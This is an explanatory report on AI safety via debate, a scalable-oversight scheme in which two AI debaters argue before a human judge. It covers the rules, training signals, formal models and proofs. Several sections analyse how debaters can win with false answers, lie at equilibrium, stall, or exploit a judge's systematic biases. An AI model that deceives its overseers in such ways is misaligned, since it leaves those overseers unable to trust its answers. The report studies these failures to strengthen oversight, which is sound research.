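# What AI safety via debate converges to when a human judge decides what is true

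## How a debate is run and what the judge's verdict does

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training advanced AI systems under human supervision. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a judge gives a verdict on which one won, and training adjusts both systems to win more often. The judge may be a person or, in many experiments, a language model standing in for one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a system trained this way would answer honestly even where it knows far more than the person judging it.

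### Why a judge would need a debate

Debate is a proposal in scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. Irving and colleagues motivate it with three kinds of task, in order of difficulty. People can teach a machine the first kind, such as sorting pictures, by demonstration. They cannot perform the second kind but can recognise when it is done well. For example, few people could steer a robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it lands one. The third kind is work that a person can inspect in full without being able to tell whether it is right.

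Legal drafting is one such case. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions. Using ordinary human feedback to train a model to write contracts would cost far too much, because an expert would have to read an entire contract closely to produce each training label. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, take the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. Many choices in such a project have several plausible options, and some requirements go unstated, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of code whose behaviour a human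 judge cannot work out by reading it.

A second system, as capable as the first, could point to the faulty clause or the discarded analyses. The judge would then have to check one flaw, which is usually much less work than finding it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, is good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero plays the best reply and the two copies finish the game, the novice only has to see which side has the higher score.

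### The rules, and a holiday

The simplest version of the game runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains the other loses.

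The judge also needs an instruction in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

*AI Safety via Debate* illustrates the method with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which makes Alaska look like the better choice. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a later paper on the human side of the method, continues the same exchange to a verdict, in which Bali wins because the debater for Alaska has no further reply.

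The debate stops when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind and resigns. It does not stop as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge may still change sides. In this debate, the judge changed sides twice in four statements, and had felt sure before hearing about the passport.

The debate left out most of what could be said about where to go. Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is mild in summer, and Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States. A debater who abandons a line of argument to raise such points loses. If Alice had answered Bob's opening with "Hawaii" instead of the passport objection, Bob should have won, since Bali had already beaten Alaska. The full reason for an answer is a branching tree of every point and every reply, which is far too large to show to anyone, so a debate follows a single path through it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*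 sketches another path, in which Alice says Bali is too hot, Bob says the traveller prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says Alaska is warm in the summer, and Bob says it is January. Alaska loses on that path too. If Alice is good at predicting which path gives her the best chance, and she loses on that one, the judge has evidence that she would have lost on the rest. But if she overlooks her best objection, her loss gives the judge very little evidence about the other paths.

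Researchers have since varied the format. The original rules don't assign sides, so neither debater has to defend something false. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a version in which the judge chooses between two answers and each debater must argue for one of them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), both debaters write at the same time so that neither has the advantage of speaking second. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player solves a mathematics problem and the other criticises the solution. Theoretical work mostly keeps to the older form. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), for example, describes alternating arguments and a human judge who rules on whether the transcript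 proves the answer.

### The verdict is the whole training signal

Debaters learn by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which a system becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. In debate, the reward comes from the judge's verdict. Bowman gives the example of a judge who ends up 75 per cent confident in answer A, which earns the debater for A a small positive reward and the debater for B a small negative one. Kenton and colleagues ask their judge, a language model, for eight separate votes and reward each debater with their share. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. A single model plays both debaters and learns from both sides' games. It is also penalised for bad formatting and for exceeding a word limit, but no part of the reward depends on whether Alice's solution is correct.

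If Alice's solution is wrong but six of the eight votes go to her anyway, she still receives 0.75, and training still pushes the model towards producing more solutions like that one. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers to their problems, but deliberately kept them out of debate training and used them only to measure its progress, because debate is meant for problems where correct answers aren't available. Where they are available, a developer can simply train on them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* similarly says that debaters learn only to win and have no interest in truth apart from what the judge decides.

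The judge's verdicts continue to shape the system's answers after training. In the original proposal, the trained system answers directly, without a debate or judge, so its answers reflect whatever habits the verdicts trained into it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep the debate running after training, without human feedback, and trust the first model's output as long as the second does not point out a flaw. But the second model learned what counts as a flaw from the same verdicts. People are also too slow to judge every training debate, so Irving and colleagues expected a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most of them, which adds that model's errors.

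Such training might settle at an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing strategy alone. If the judge can rank any two destinations and puts Bali first, there is an equilibrium in which both debaters answer Bali, since either one would lose by switching to Alaska. Irving and colleagues hope that at equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This hope rests on their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

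The equilibrium depends on the judge. With a judge who will not believe that any passport office can deliver in two weeks, Alice's objection now wins, and both debaters will learn to answer Alaska, no matter how fast the passport office really is.

Equilibria also differ in strength. In the strongest kind, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is a debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does. In a weaker kind, called a Stackelberg equilibrium, some reply beats each dishonest strategy, but that reply may depend on the lie in complicated ways, and training has to find it. Li and colleagues consider dominant strategies much easier to train for and more stable once reached.

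### Truth, prior belief and what the judge accepts

A verdict for Bali could reflect the truth, meaning that Bali really is the better trip for this traveller. It could instead reflect what the judge believed before the debate, or what the judge accepts after hearing both sides.

In the holiday example, the judge favoured Bali before anyone mentioned passports and chose Bali at the end, so the verdict alone doesn't show whether the argument made any difference. It also doesn't establish that Bali was right. If the passport office has a backlog and an expedited passport currently takes six weeks, then Bob's last statement was false, Alice failed to say so, and the judge accepted a trip the traveller can't take. Bob still gets the same reward as he would have for telling the truth.

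Carro and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the three by recording each of them. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Each judge picks a statement and gives a confidence from 0 to 100, reads the debate, and then picks again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with the correct general belief about the topic and half with the mistaken one. For example, a judge who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably suppose that American policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. The researchers can therefore tell judges who changed from wrong to right apart from those who were right all along, and count those who gave up a true belief after reading the debate.

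The verdict a judge reaches after a few short statements is only a stand-in for a more thorough judgement. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes one ideal, the answer a person would give if they had their biases pointed out, had access to all the world's knowledge and could think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, which is unrelated to equilibrium in a game. A more modest ideal suits debate better. This is the reflected verdict, which is what a particular judge would conclude after hearing the best arguments on every side. Training moves the debaters towards answers that the judge will accept. The rest of this report is about when the answer a judge accepts after hearing both sides is true.

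### Completeness, soundness and systematic error

A debate needs both completeness and soundness to get things right. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a correct answer can win. If expedited passports do arrive in two weeks, for example, Bob can win with Bali whatever Alice says. Soundness means that an honest opponent can beat a debater who defends a wrong answer, so if they take six weeks, Alice can win however well Bob argues for Bali. If the judge always sides with Bali, the debate has perfect completeness when Bali is the right answer, but no soundness, because Bob also wins when Bali is wrong.

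Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this with two numbers, completeness (c), which is above one half, and soundness (s), which is below it. When a claim is true, the honest debater must persuade the judge with probability at least c against any opponent. When the claim is false, no debater may persuade the judge with probability greater than s against an honest opponent. c need not be close to 1, or s close to 0, because one can repeat the debate and take the majority result. If the honest side wins 60 per cent of the time and the results are independent, the majority of 101 debates will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

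A human judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. A systematic error follows a pattern, so repetition and averaging do not remove it. A judge who is convinced that passports always take two months will give the same wrong verdict 101 times. The UK AISI post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that sampling more answers is enough to see through random noise, but getting around a systematic error requires asking different questions. Bowman worries about blind spots of this sort, meaning topics or types of argument on which people keep going wrong however often someone corrects them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect systematic flaws in human judgement on tasks that lack clear criteria for success. These tasks include open-ended research, which is one of the main reasons for wanting debate.

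To test whether the contest itself helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer and nobody opposes it. The judge can question the consultant, which is rewarded only if the judge picks that answer. A consultant for Bali has no reason to mention passports, so a judge who doesn't think to ask about them will never hear of them. Carro and colleagues use consultancy to imitate reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds a third arrangement, in which the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer, and tests which of the three gives a weaker judge the most accurate reward label for a stronger model's work.

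## The assumption that honest debaters win

Debate trains honest systems only if honest debaters win. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this claim as empirical, so it could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. A more exact version, the honesty-wins assumption, is that when both debaters play well, the one defending the true answer wins.

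Later work treats the assumption as a requirement that designers must meet. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument requires a form of debate in which both debaters are honest at the game's global equilibrium, even with realistic limits on computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a form of debate as successful if every equilibrium leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. This standard allows a few questions on which lying is the better strategy. Li and colleagues designed their version to make honesty the best strategy on every question.

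### Why lying might be harder, and why it might not

Irving and colleagues built a website to try the idea on people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge doesn't. The debaters can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel, which can't be faked. Suppose Alice, who is honest, says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, arguing for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob now has to explain those pixels too. Alice can read her next answer off the picture, while Bob has to invent one that fits everything he has already said. The researchers ran no formal experiment, but when they played the game themselves, they found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew it.

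The rules also help the honest side. In competitive debating, a speaker loses marks for leaving any of the opponent's points unanswered. Under these rules, a debater needs to expose only one flaw, so a liar has to defend every statement. A debater may also say that a question is too hard to settle, as long as she can defend that answer against the opponent, so an honest debater has an alternative to bluffing. Irving and colleagues add a theorem about debates before a judge who never makes mistakes.

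Irving and colleagues are much less sure about human judges. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that the judge rejects, even though both debaters accept them. This reflects what psychologists call belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion instead of by its logic. Irving and colleagues think debate works above some threshold of judging ability, but they don't know whether people are above it. They suggest using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, teaching people to judge, or keeping to questions that people judge well.

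Some other doubts about this assumption would apply even to an unbiased judge. A debate follows one line of argument, but many judgements require weighing a lot of separate evidence. A debater can summarise the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary, but this is only sure to work when the pieces combine in a simple way, such as by addition. Some arguments may also use concepts that nobody can explain to the judge. And if the judge changes sides after every statement, the winner depends on where the debate stops. Researchers can at least detect that last problem by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate.

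Training might also fail to stay at an honest equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. A debater who goes back to lying then starts to win.

### What the equilibrium depends on

One can work out what wins a debate without knowing which answer is true. The judge's verdict function takes the question, the two answers and all the statements, and gives the probability that Alice wins. Suppose each debater can say any sentence up to the length limit. The last speaker picks the sentence that gives them the best chance of winning. The debater before them picks a sentence knowing how the last speaker will reply, and so on back to the first statement. This gives Alice's chance of winning for every pair of answers, which is the value of the debate over that pair. Both debaters then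 choose their answers with these values in mind.

This calculation doesn't use the true answer. If two worlds have different truths but the same verdict function, they have the same game and equilibria. In the holiday example, a judge who only reads Bob's claim about expedited passports will react the same way whether they take two weeks or six. If the judge can look up current waiting times, Alice can point to the six-week figure in the world where passports take that long, so the two worlds have different equilibria.

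Truth therefore matters only where it changes what debaters can show the judge. There may be a document, a pixel or a measurement that nobody can fake. Debaters also have limited computing power, and a false story that fits every detail might take more than they have to construct, so the judge would never hear it. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie relies on one or both of these limits.

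*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* has a similar result. It models the judge as a verifier, a function that takes a question and a debate and returns an answer. Each valid verifier supports exactly one set of answers to all the questions, but this does not establish that those answers are true. Earlier models of debate as a repeated game included the assumption that the equilibrium answer was correct.

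A small example shows how sharply the outcome can change. Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, and two debaters choose their answers at the same time. If they choose the same answer, each wins half the time. If they choose different answers and both argue as well as possible, the debater with the true answer wins with a fixed probability. The table gives the chance that Alice, one of the debaters, wins when that probability is 0.7 and when it is 0.45.

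| Alice's answer | Bob's answer | True answer wins 0.7 | True answer wins 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True | False | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| False | True | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| False | False | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the true answer wins a contested debate with probability 0.7, Alice and Bob each do better by giving it whatever the other says, so both do. At 0.45, both do better with the false answer, so the trained system gives it every time, even though the judge would side with the truth in nearly half of contested debates. Repeating the debate makes this worse. If the true side wins each of 101 independent debates with probability 0.45, it wins the majority only about 16 per cent of the time.

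Average accuracy can therefore be misleading. Suppose the true answer wins with probability 0.7 on 90 per cent of questions and 0.45 on the rest, and the debaters can tell which questions are which. The judge sides with the truth in 67.5 per cent of contested debates overall, but the trained system is right on 90 per cent of questions and always wrong on the rest. A developer couldn't detect this failure from the average, even if those were the questions they cared about most.

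So far the judge has followed a fixed rule. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) considers a judge who chooses the best response to the debaters' strategies. When the debaters can say anything without penalty and only want to win, there is what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the transcript carries no information about the answer and the judge does no better than before the debate. The judge knows that each debater would say the same things whatever the truth was, and so has no reason to listen, which means the debaters gain nothing by being informative.

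### A formal model of when truth wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model to find out which debates lead to true answers. The model draws a world at random from a known range of possibilities, and both debaters see it in full. They choose their answers at the same time, then take turns arguing. The judge may then run one experiment to learn something about the world before dividing the reward between the debaters. The answer with the larger share becomes the outcome, and the debate error is the distance between that outcome and the truth.

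Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if equilibrium play never produces an error in any possible world. A weaker version allows errors of up to ε in each world, and another requires only that the average error across worlds be at most ε.

In a simple case called feature debate, the world is a list of facts, or features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the true answer is a number that depends on some of them. Each argument reveals the value of one feature. The debaters can't lie about features, because the judge could check one and punish the liar. Each debater reveals N features, and the judge then estimates the answer from everything revealed so far. The judge starts with correct beliefs about how likely each world is and updates them correctly, except for ignoring that the debaters chose what to reveal. A debater's reward depends on whose answer is closer to the judge's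 final estimate, so the best strategy is to predict that estimate and give it as the answer.

The main positive result is that a feature debate is truth-promoting if the answer depends on no more than N features. For example, a contract might be valid only if it contains three particular clauses, each equally likely to be present or missing. If each debater can make three arguments, Alice can reveal all three clauses when they are present, which makes the judge certain that the contract is valid. If one is missing, Bob can reveal that. Either way, a debater with the correct answer can prove it without help, so both give the correct answer.

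Now suppose the contract needs six clauses, and all six are present. Alice can still reveal only three, and Bob spends his turns on irrelevant facts. The judge thinks each of the three remaining clauses has an even chance of being there, and so estimates the probability that the contract is valid at 0.125. Both debaters therefore give that answer, when the truth is 1. No one has lied, and the judge has calculated the odds correctly, but proving the true answer takes more statements than the honest side has.

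The general negative result is that if the answer depends on N + 1 features, just one too many, the error can be as large as possible in the worst world and can average one half across worlds. Asking whether the number of features equal to 1 is odd or even produces this average error. Odd and even remain equally likely until the judge has seen every feature, so both debaters answer one half. If the judge instead starts out believing that most features are 0, each newly revealed 1 makes the judge confidently change sides, which is the kind of swinging that worried Irving and colleagues.

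A debater can also stall. Suppose Bob raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix, and both happen to be real. Alice has to use a turn to reveal the fix. If each problem takes several statements to answer, Bob can use up all of Alice's turns before she gets to the main point.

Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the speaking order as one way to spot a failing debate. If the swap changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. The six-clause contract example would still pass this test, because the judge ends at 0.125 whoever speaks first.

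Longer debates help more gradually when the facts are independent pieces of evidence for or against a claim. Each fact multiplies the odds by some amount, and each debater presents their strongest facts. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, one fact in favour multiplies the odds by eight, and six facts against each cut the odds in half. Together, the evidence gives odds of 1 to 8, or a probability of about 11 per cent. If each side can present only one fact, the judge ends at 4 to 1 in favour, or 80 per cent. With up to three facts each, the judge ends at even odds, and with up to six each, at the correct odds of 1 to 8. The error comes entirely from evidence that a side had no time to present, so a short debate favours the side with a few strong points over the side with many weak ones.

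All these results assume a judge with correct starting beliefs. Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to future work, but their model shows where bias would matter. In the contract with three clauses, a judge with mistaken expectations still reaches the right answer, because nothing relevant is left to guess, unless the judge had ruled out from the start what the clauses show. In the evidence example, a judge who starts at 20 to 1 in favour hears all seven facts and still ends at 2.5 to 1 in favour, or about 71 per cent.

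### Interested parties with checkable facts

Economists had studied similar problems long before anyone proposed AI debate. In their models, people with a stake in a decision can hide facts from the decision-maker but can't falsify them, because the decision-maker can check whatever they disclose. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between such people brings out all the relevant facts.

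In "Relying on the Information of Interested Parties" (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts found that a sophisticated judge who knows what facts could exist and what each party wants may not need competition between the parties. Such a judge can assume the worst about anything left out. A seller whose product is better than the worst then has a reason to prove it, and staying silent amounts to admitting a defect. If the judge is less sophisticated or less informed, competition isn't generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for prior knowledge and suspicion, because each party will reveal what the other hides.

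This result is encouraging for debate, where the two sides' interests are completely opposed. But it concerns facts the judge can check, and most sentences in a debate are claims the judge has to accept or reject without checking. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) starts from the similar idea that the side that is right usually has more and better arguments. It treats the rule for picking the winner as something to design, because a poor rule can waste that advantage.

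*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) shows how much can depend on the rule. In its model, five equally important facts each support one of two sides, and the right decision is the one that most of them support. Both debaters know all five facts, but the listener has time to hear only two. The facts could be, for example, expert reports on which of two television channels is better on each weekday.

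There are 32 possible combinations of reports. If one debater speaks alone and wins by citing any two favourable days, the listener decides wrongly in 10 of the 32. The best rule for a single speaker reduces this to four. If both debaters speak at the same time, the best rule leads to the equivalent of five mistakes. If one speaks first and the other replies, the best rule leads to three.

Under that rule, if the first debater cites Monday's report, the second can win only by citing Tuesday's. Citing Wednesday's loses, even though Wednesday counts just as much. Taken literally, the Monday and Wednesday reports give each side one point. But the second debater would have cited Tuesday's report if it had helped, so the listener can infer that it also favored the first debater. The rule therefore requires the listener to draw inferences from what a debater leaves out, which Kovařík and Carey's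 judge doesn't do.

Glazer and Rubinstein found signs that people already think this way. They asked 58 students whether Wednesday or Thursday was the better reply to an argument about Tuesday, and about 69 per cent chose Wednesday. But rules simple enough to state in everyday words can do badly. In one example, there are five capital cities, some in the Far East and some elsewhere. If a reply must cite a city from the same group as the opponent's, the judge makes seven mistakes, the fewest possible under any two-sided rule that mentions only the two groups. If a single speaker must instead cite two cities from the same group, the judge makes only four. For judges who follow rules like these, adding an opponent makes the decisions worse.

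In a different kind of debate, the listener never picks the wrong side. The first debater names three facts as supporting their side, and the second wins by proving that one of them doesn't. If the first debater is right, they can name three facts that support them. If they are wrong, at most two facts support them, so any list of three must contain a false claim. The listener has to check only one fact. Refuting a lie is easier than telling one in this debate, which is very close to what Irving and colleagues hoped for. It works because the second debater knows which claim is false and the listener can check it. Neither condition is guaranteed in AI debate, where an argument may contain a flaw that nobody can locate.

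*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that opposed interests can also backfire when presenting evidence is costly. In court, for example, each side must pay lawyers to find and prepare documents. A party with only mildly favourable evidence may expect the other side's disclosures to move the judge closer to the truth anyway, and decide that its own evidence isn't worth the expense. Both parties then reveal less than they would alone, and in some cases the judge ends up worse off with two opposed parties than with one. The opposite happens when hiding evidence costs money, for instance through fines, and adding a party then always helps the judge.

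### The experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image, while the debaters saw the whole image. One debater named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. They then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal to the judge, but they couldn't fake any. The debater whose digit the judge considered more likely was the winner.

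The researchers approximated best play by both sides with a search method instead of training debaters. The search had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 possible continuations before each move. They compared the results with how often the judge recognised the digit from randomly chosen pixels. In another version, the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong one.

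| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, lie left open | Debate, lie named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The first column gives the judge's accuracy, and the other two give how often the honest side won. With random pixels the judge chose among all ten digits, while in the last column it compared only two. But there the honest side counted as winning only if it beat all nine possible lies, so the comparison was not tilted in its favour. Making the liar commit to one digit prevents it from switching to another when the pixels turn out badly. This helped most with four pixels, where it raised the honest side's wins by more than 25 percentage points.

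With six pixels, some lie still won on about 11 per cent of images. On those images, debaters free to choose their own answers would have a reason to give the wrong digit. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit. An 8 has strokes where a 5 has empty space, so an honest debater could have disproved the 8 by revealing one empty pixel, but the rules didn't allow it.

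The judge also had an advantage that human judges would lack, because the researchers had trained it beforehand on random pixels from correctly labeled images. They kept it fixed during the debates, so its verdicts were already fairly accurate before any debater made a move. The experiment shows that honest debaters can lead such a judge to the right answer much more often than random evidence does. For the questions debate is meant to answer, nobody has correct labels to train a judge on.

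## Proofs that treat the human judge as an oracle

Without known correct answers, researchers can't measure how often debate gets a question right. Theorists avoid this problem by defining the correct answer as the one human judgment would produce given unlimited time. They then try to prove that a short debate gives the same answer. The proofs come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

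### From a judge alone to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues first replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power.

Alone, such a judge can settle the questions in a class called P, which a polynomial-time program can answer directly. If one debater can present evidence, the judge can also settle questions in NP, where a correct answer may be hard to find but is easy to check. For example, it can be very hard to work out whether a large map can be filled in with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. But if Alice presents a coloured map, the judge only has to check the borders. Irving and colleagues compare P to training on answers that people supply, and NP to training on people's ratings of what a system produces.

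Adding an opponent lets the judge settle harder questions. Suppose the question is whether some delivery timetable would work no matter which ten roads closed. Alice proposes a timetable, Bob names the ten closures most likely to ruin it, and the judge checks that one case. If Bob plays perfectly and the timetable still works, it would work for any ten closures. Each further move lets the judge settle still harder questions. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because one can rewrite any question in PSPACE as a game with alternating moves and a simple check of who won.

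Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. There are 82,025 primes below 1,048,576 (2^20). Suppose Alice says there are 82,026. The judge asks her how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 82,026, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and tested one number instead of more than a million.

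Doubling the range adds only one more split, so a debate about all numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits would take about 1,000 splits. But Alice has to know the right counts, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^500 steps, more than any computer could perform. This is why the theorem assumes unbounded debaters. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude that, in theory, the models' abilities, rather than the judge's, limit what debate can answer.

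### The human as an oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle, H, because a human judge has no code that anyone can inspect. An oracle answers any yes-or-no question in one step, but its workings are hidden. A set of written instructions, M, describes how to answer the main question and when to consult H. The correct answer is defined as whatever M produces when H answers every question put to it.

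Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. M's instructions are to search for studies, exclude any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks and measured final exam results, and then run a specified statistical analysis. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgment, so M has to query H about each study. If the search finds 400 studies, H has to make 400 judgments. The debate is meant to shortcut this full computation, in which all of M is carried out and a person answers every query. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a less technical account of this work, describes the goal as giving the AI the same training incentives that unlimited human judgment would.

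The theorems therefore prove only that debate agrees with the full computation over human judgments, which can be wrong about the world. Suppose 30 of the 400 studies share a statistical mistake that every expert overlooks. M keeps all 30 because H sees nothing wrong with them, and the resulting answer is correct by the theorems' definition. A debater who left those studies out would be departing from M, and an honest opponent could win by pointing this out.

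The debaters can also consult H in this model. In practice, they use what they learned in training to predict what people would say. Only the judge's questions go to real people, so only those count towards the human effort required. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate how accurately AI systems can predict human judgment.

### Whether the full computation is safe

In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post Irving wrote with Brown-Cohen, a reader asked what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable. Irving replied that debate speeds up a large computation that one could, in principle, perform in full by following every branch. He divided the safety of debate into two questions, whether the full computation and slightly altered versions of it are safe, and whether training for debate produces one of those versions.

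The theorems address only whether training can reach the full computation. They show that an honest debater has a winning strategy it can carry out within its computational limits, which gives training a suitable target, but they leave open whether training will find that strategy.

Whether the full computation is safe depends on what M instructs and how H answers, and a proof that treats H as a black box can't establish either. Irving says that systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe even before training matters. He is particularly concerned about using AI to automate safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If reviewers approve too many schemes, a debate that perfectly reproduces their judgment will also approve too many.

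### Checking a single step

The PSPACE theorem offers little reassurance about real systems, because the honest debater might need an impossible amount of computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only a little more computing than running M once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs far less computing than running M.

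In the simplest version, H always gives the same answer to the same question. The debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of M, including her prediction of H's answer to each question.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, reading only the earlier entries it relies on and asking H at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

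If Alice's final answer is wrong, she must have made a mistake, because following M correctly always leads to the correct answer. Bob can find the mistake by running M himself and comparing the results. If Alice followed M correctly, any step Bob names will pass the check. In the caffeine example, the judge needs one human judgment instead of 400.

For this to work, Alice has to commit to all her steps before she knows which one Bob will dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use cross-examination, an idea that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced in *Writeup* (2020). Each side can question copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. With language models, this only requires running a second copy or deleting earlier messages from the model's context. If Alice makes up answers to suit each question, her copies are likely to contradict one another.

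Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version without cross-examination, which repeatedly halves the computation as in the prime-counting debate. Alice describes the state of the computation at its midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this until one step is left. The judge still needs at most one answer from H but has to read a full snapshot of the computation's memory in every round, so this version is best for computations that use little memory.

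### When people give different answers

Real people disagree with each other, so the main theorem allows H's answers to be random. For example, H might say with probability 0.75 that a particular study is clearly flawed, because three-quarters of expert raters would say so. M's output then varies too. The correct answer is yes if M outputs yes more than two-thirds of the time, and no if it outputs yes less than one-third of the time.

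Alice now gives a probability for each answer instead of a prediction, and the debaters use her probability to draw the answer at random. To stop either of them from rigging the draw, each picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If Alice picks 0.62 and Bob picks 0.81, the result is 0.43. This is below 0.75, Alice's probability that the study is flawed, so the debaters answer that it is flawed and M leaves it out. The result is random as long as at least one of them picked at random. Cross-examination keeps the two numbers independent, because each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a number.

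Bob can stop the debate at any step and claim that Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then collects many human answers to that one question, and Bob wins if the share of yes answers is too far from Alice's probability. If Bob never objects, the final result stands.

Tiny errors can add up. Suppose M makes 100 queries and outputs yes only if all the answers are yes, and people would always answer yes. If Alice gives yes a probability of 99.9 per cent on each query, M outputs yes only about 90 per cent of the time, even though each of her figures is nearly right.

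The theorem therefore requires M to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if H's probabilities change by at most some small amount on every question, M's probability of outputting yes changes by less than K times that amount. K is about 100 in the example above. If M instead takes a majority vote over 101 questions on which people are evenly split, K is about 8, because one changed answer rarely changes the majority. If M outputs the answer to one question, K is about 1.

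The number of human answers the judge needs grows with the square of K. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d to 150K, rounded up, and have the judge collect 192 × d² × ln 100 answers. When K is 1, this gives:

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

The judge would need nearly 20 million human answers to settle a dispute about one step, because Alice's figure has to be within 1/(4d) of the measured share. That margin is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points, so if she says 75 per cent and the measured share is 75.2 per cent, she loses. With K at about 8, as in the majority vote, the judge would need about 1.3 billion answers.

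This number is high partly because the proof uses a loose bound. If the true share is close to 75 per cent, a more exact calculation gives the same reliability with about 1.5 million answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean version uses different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust those.

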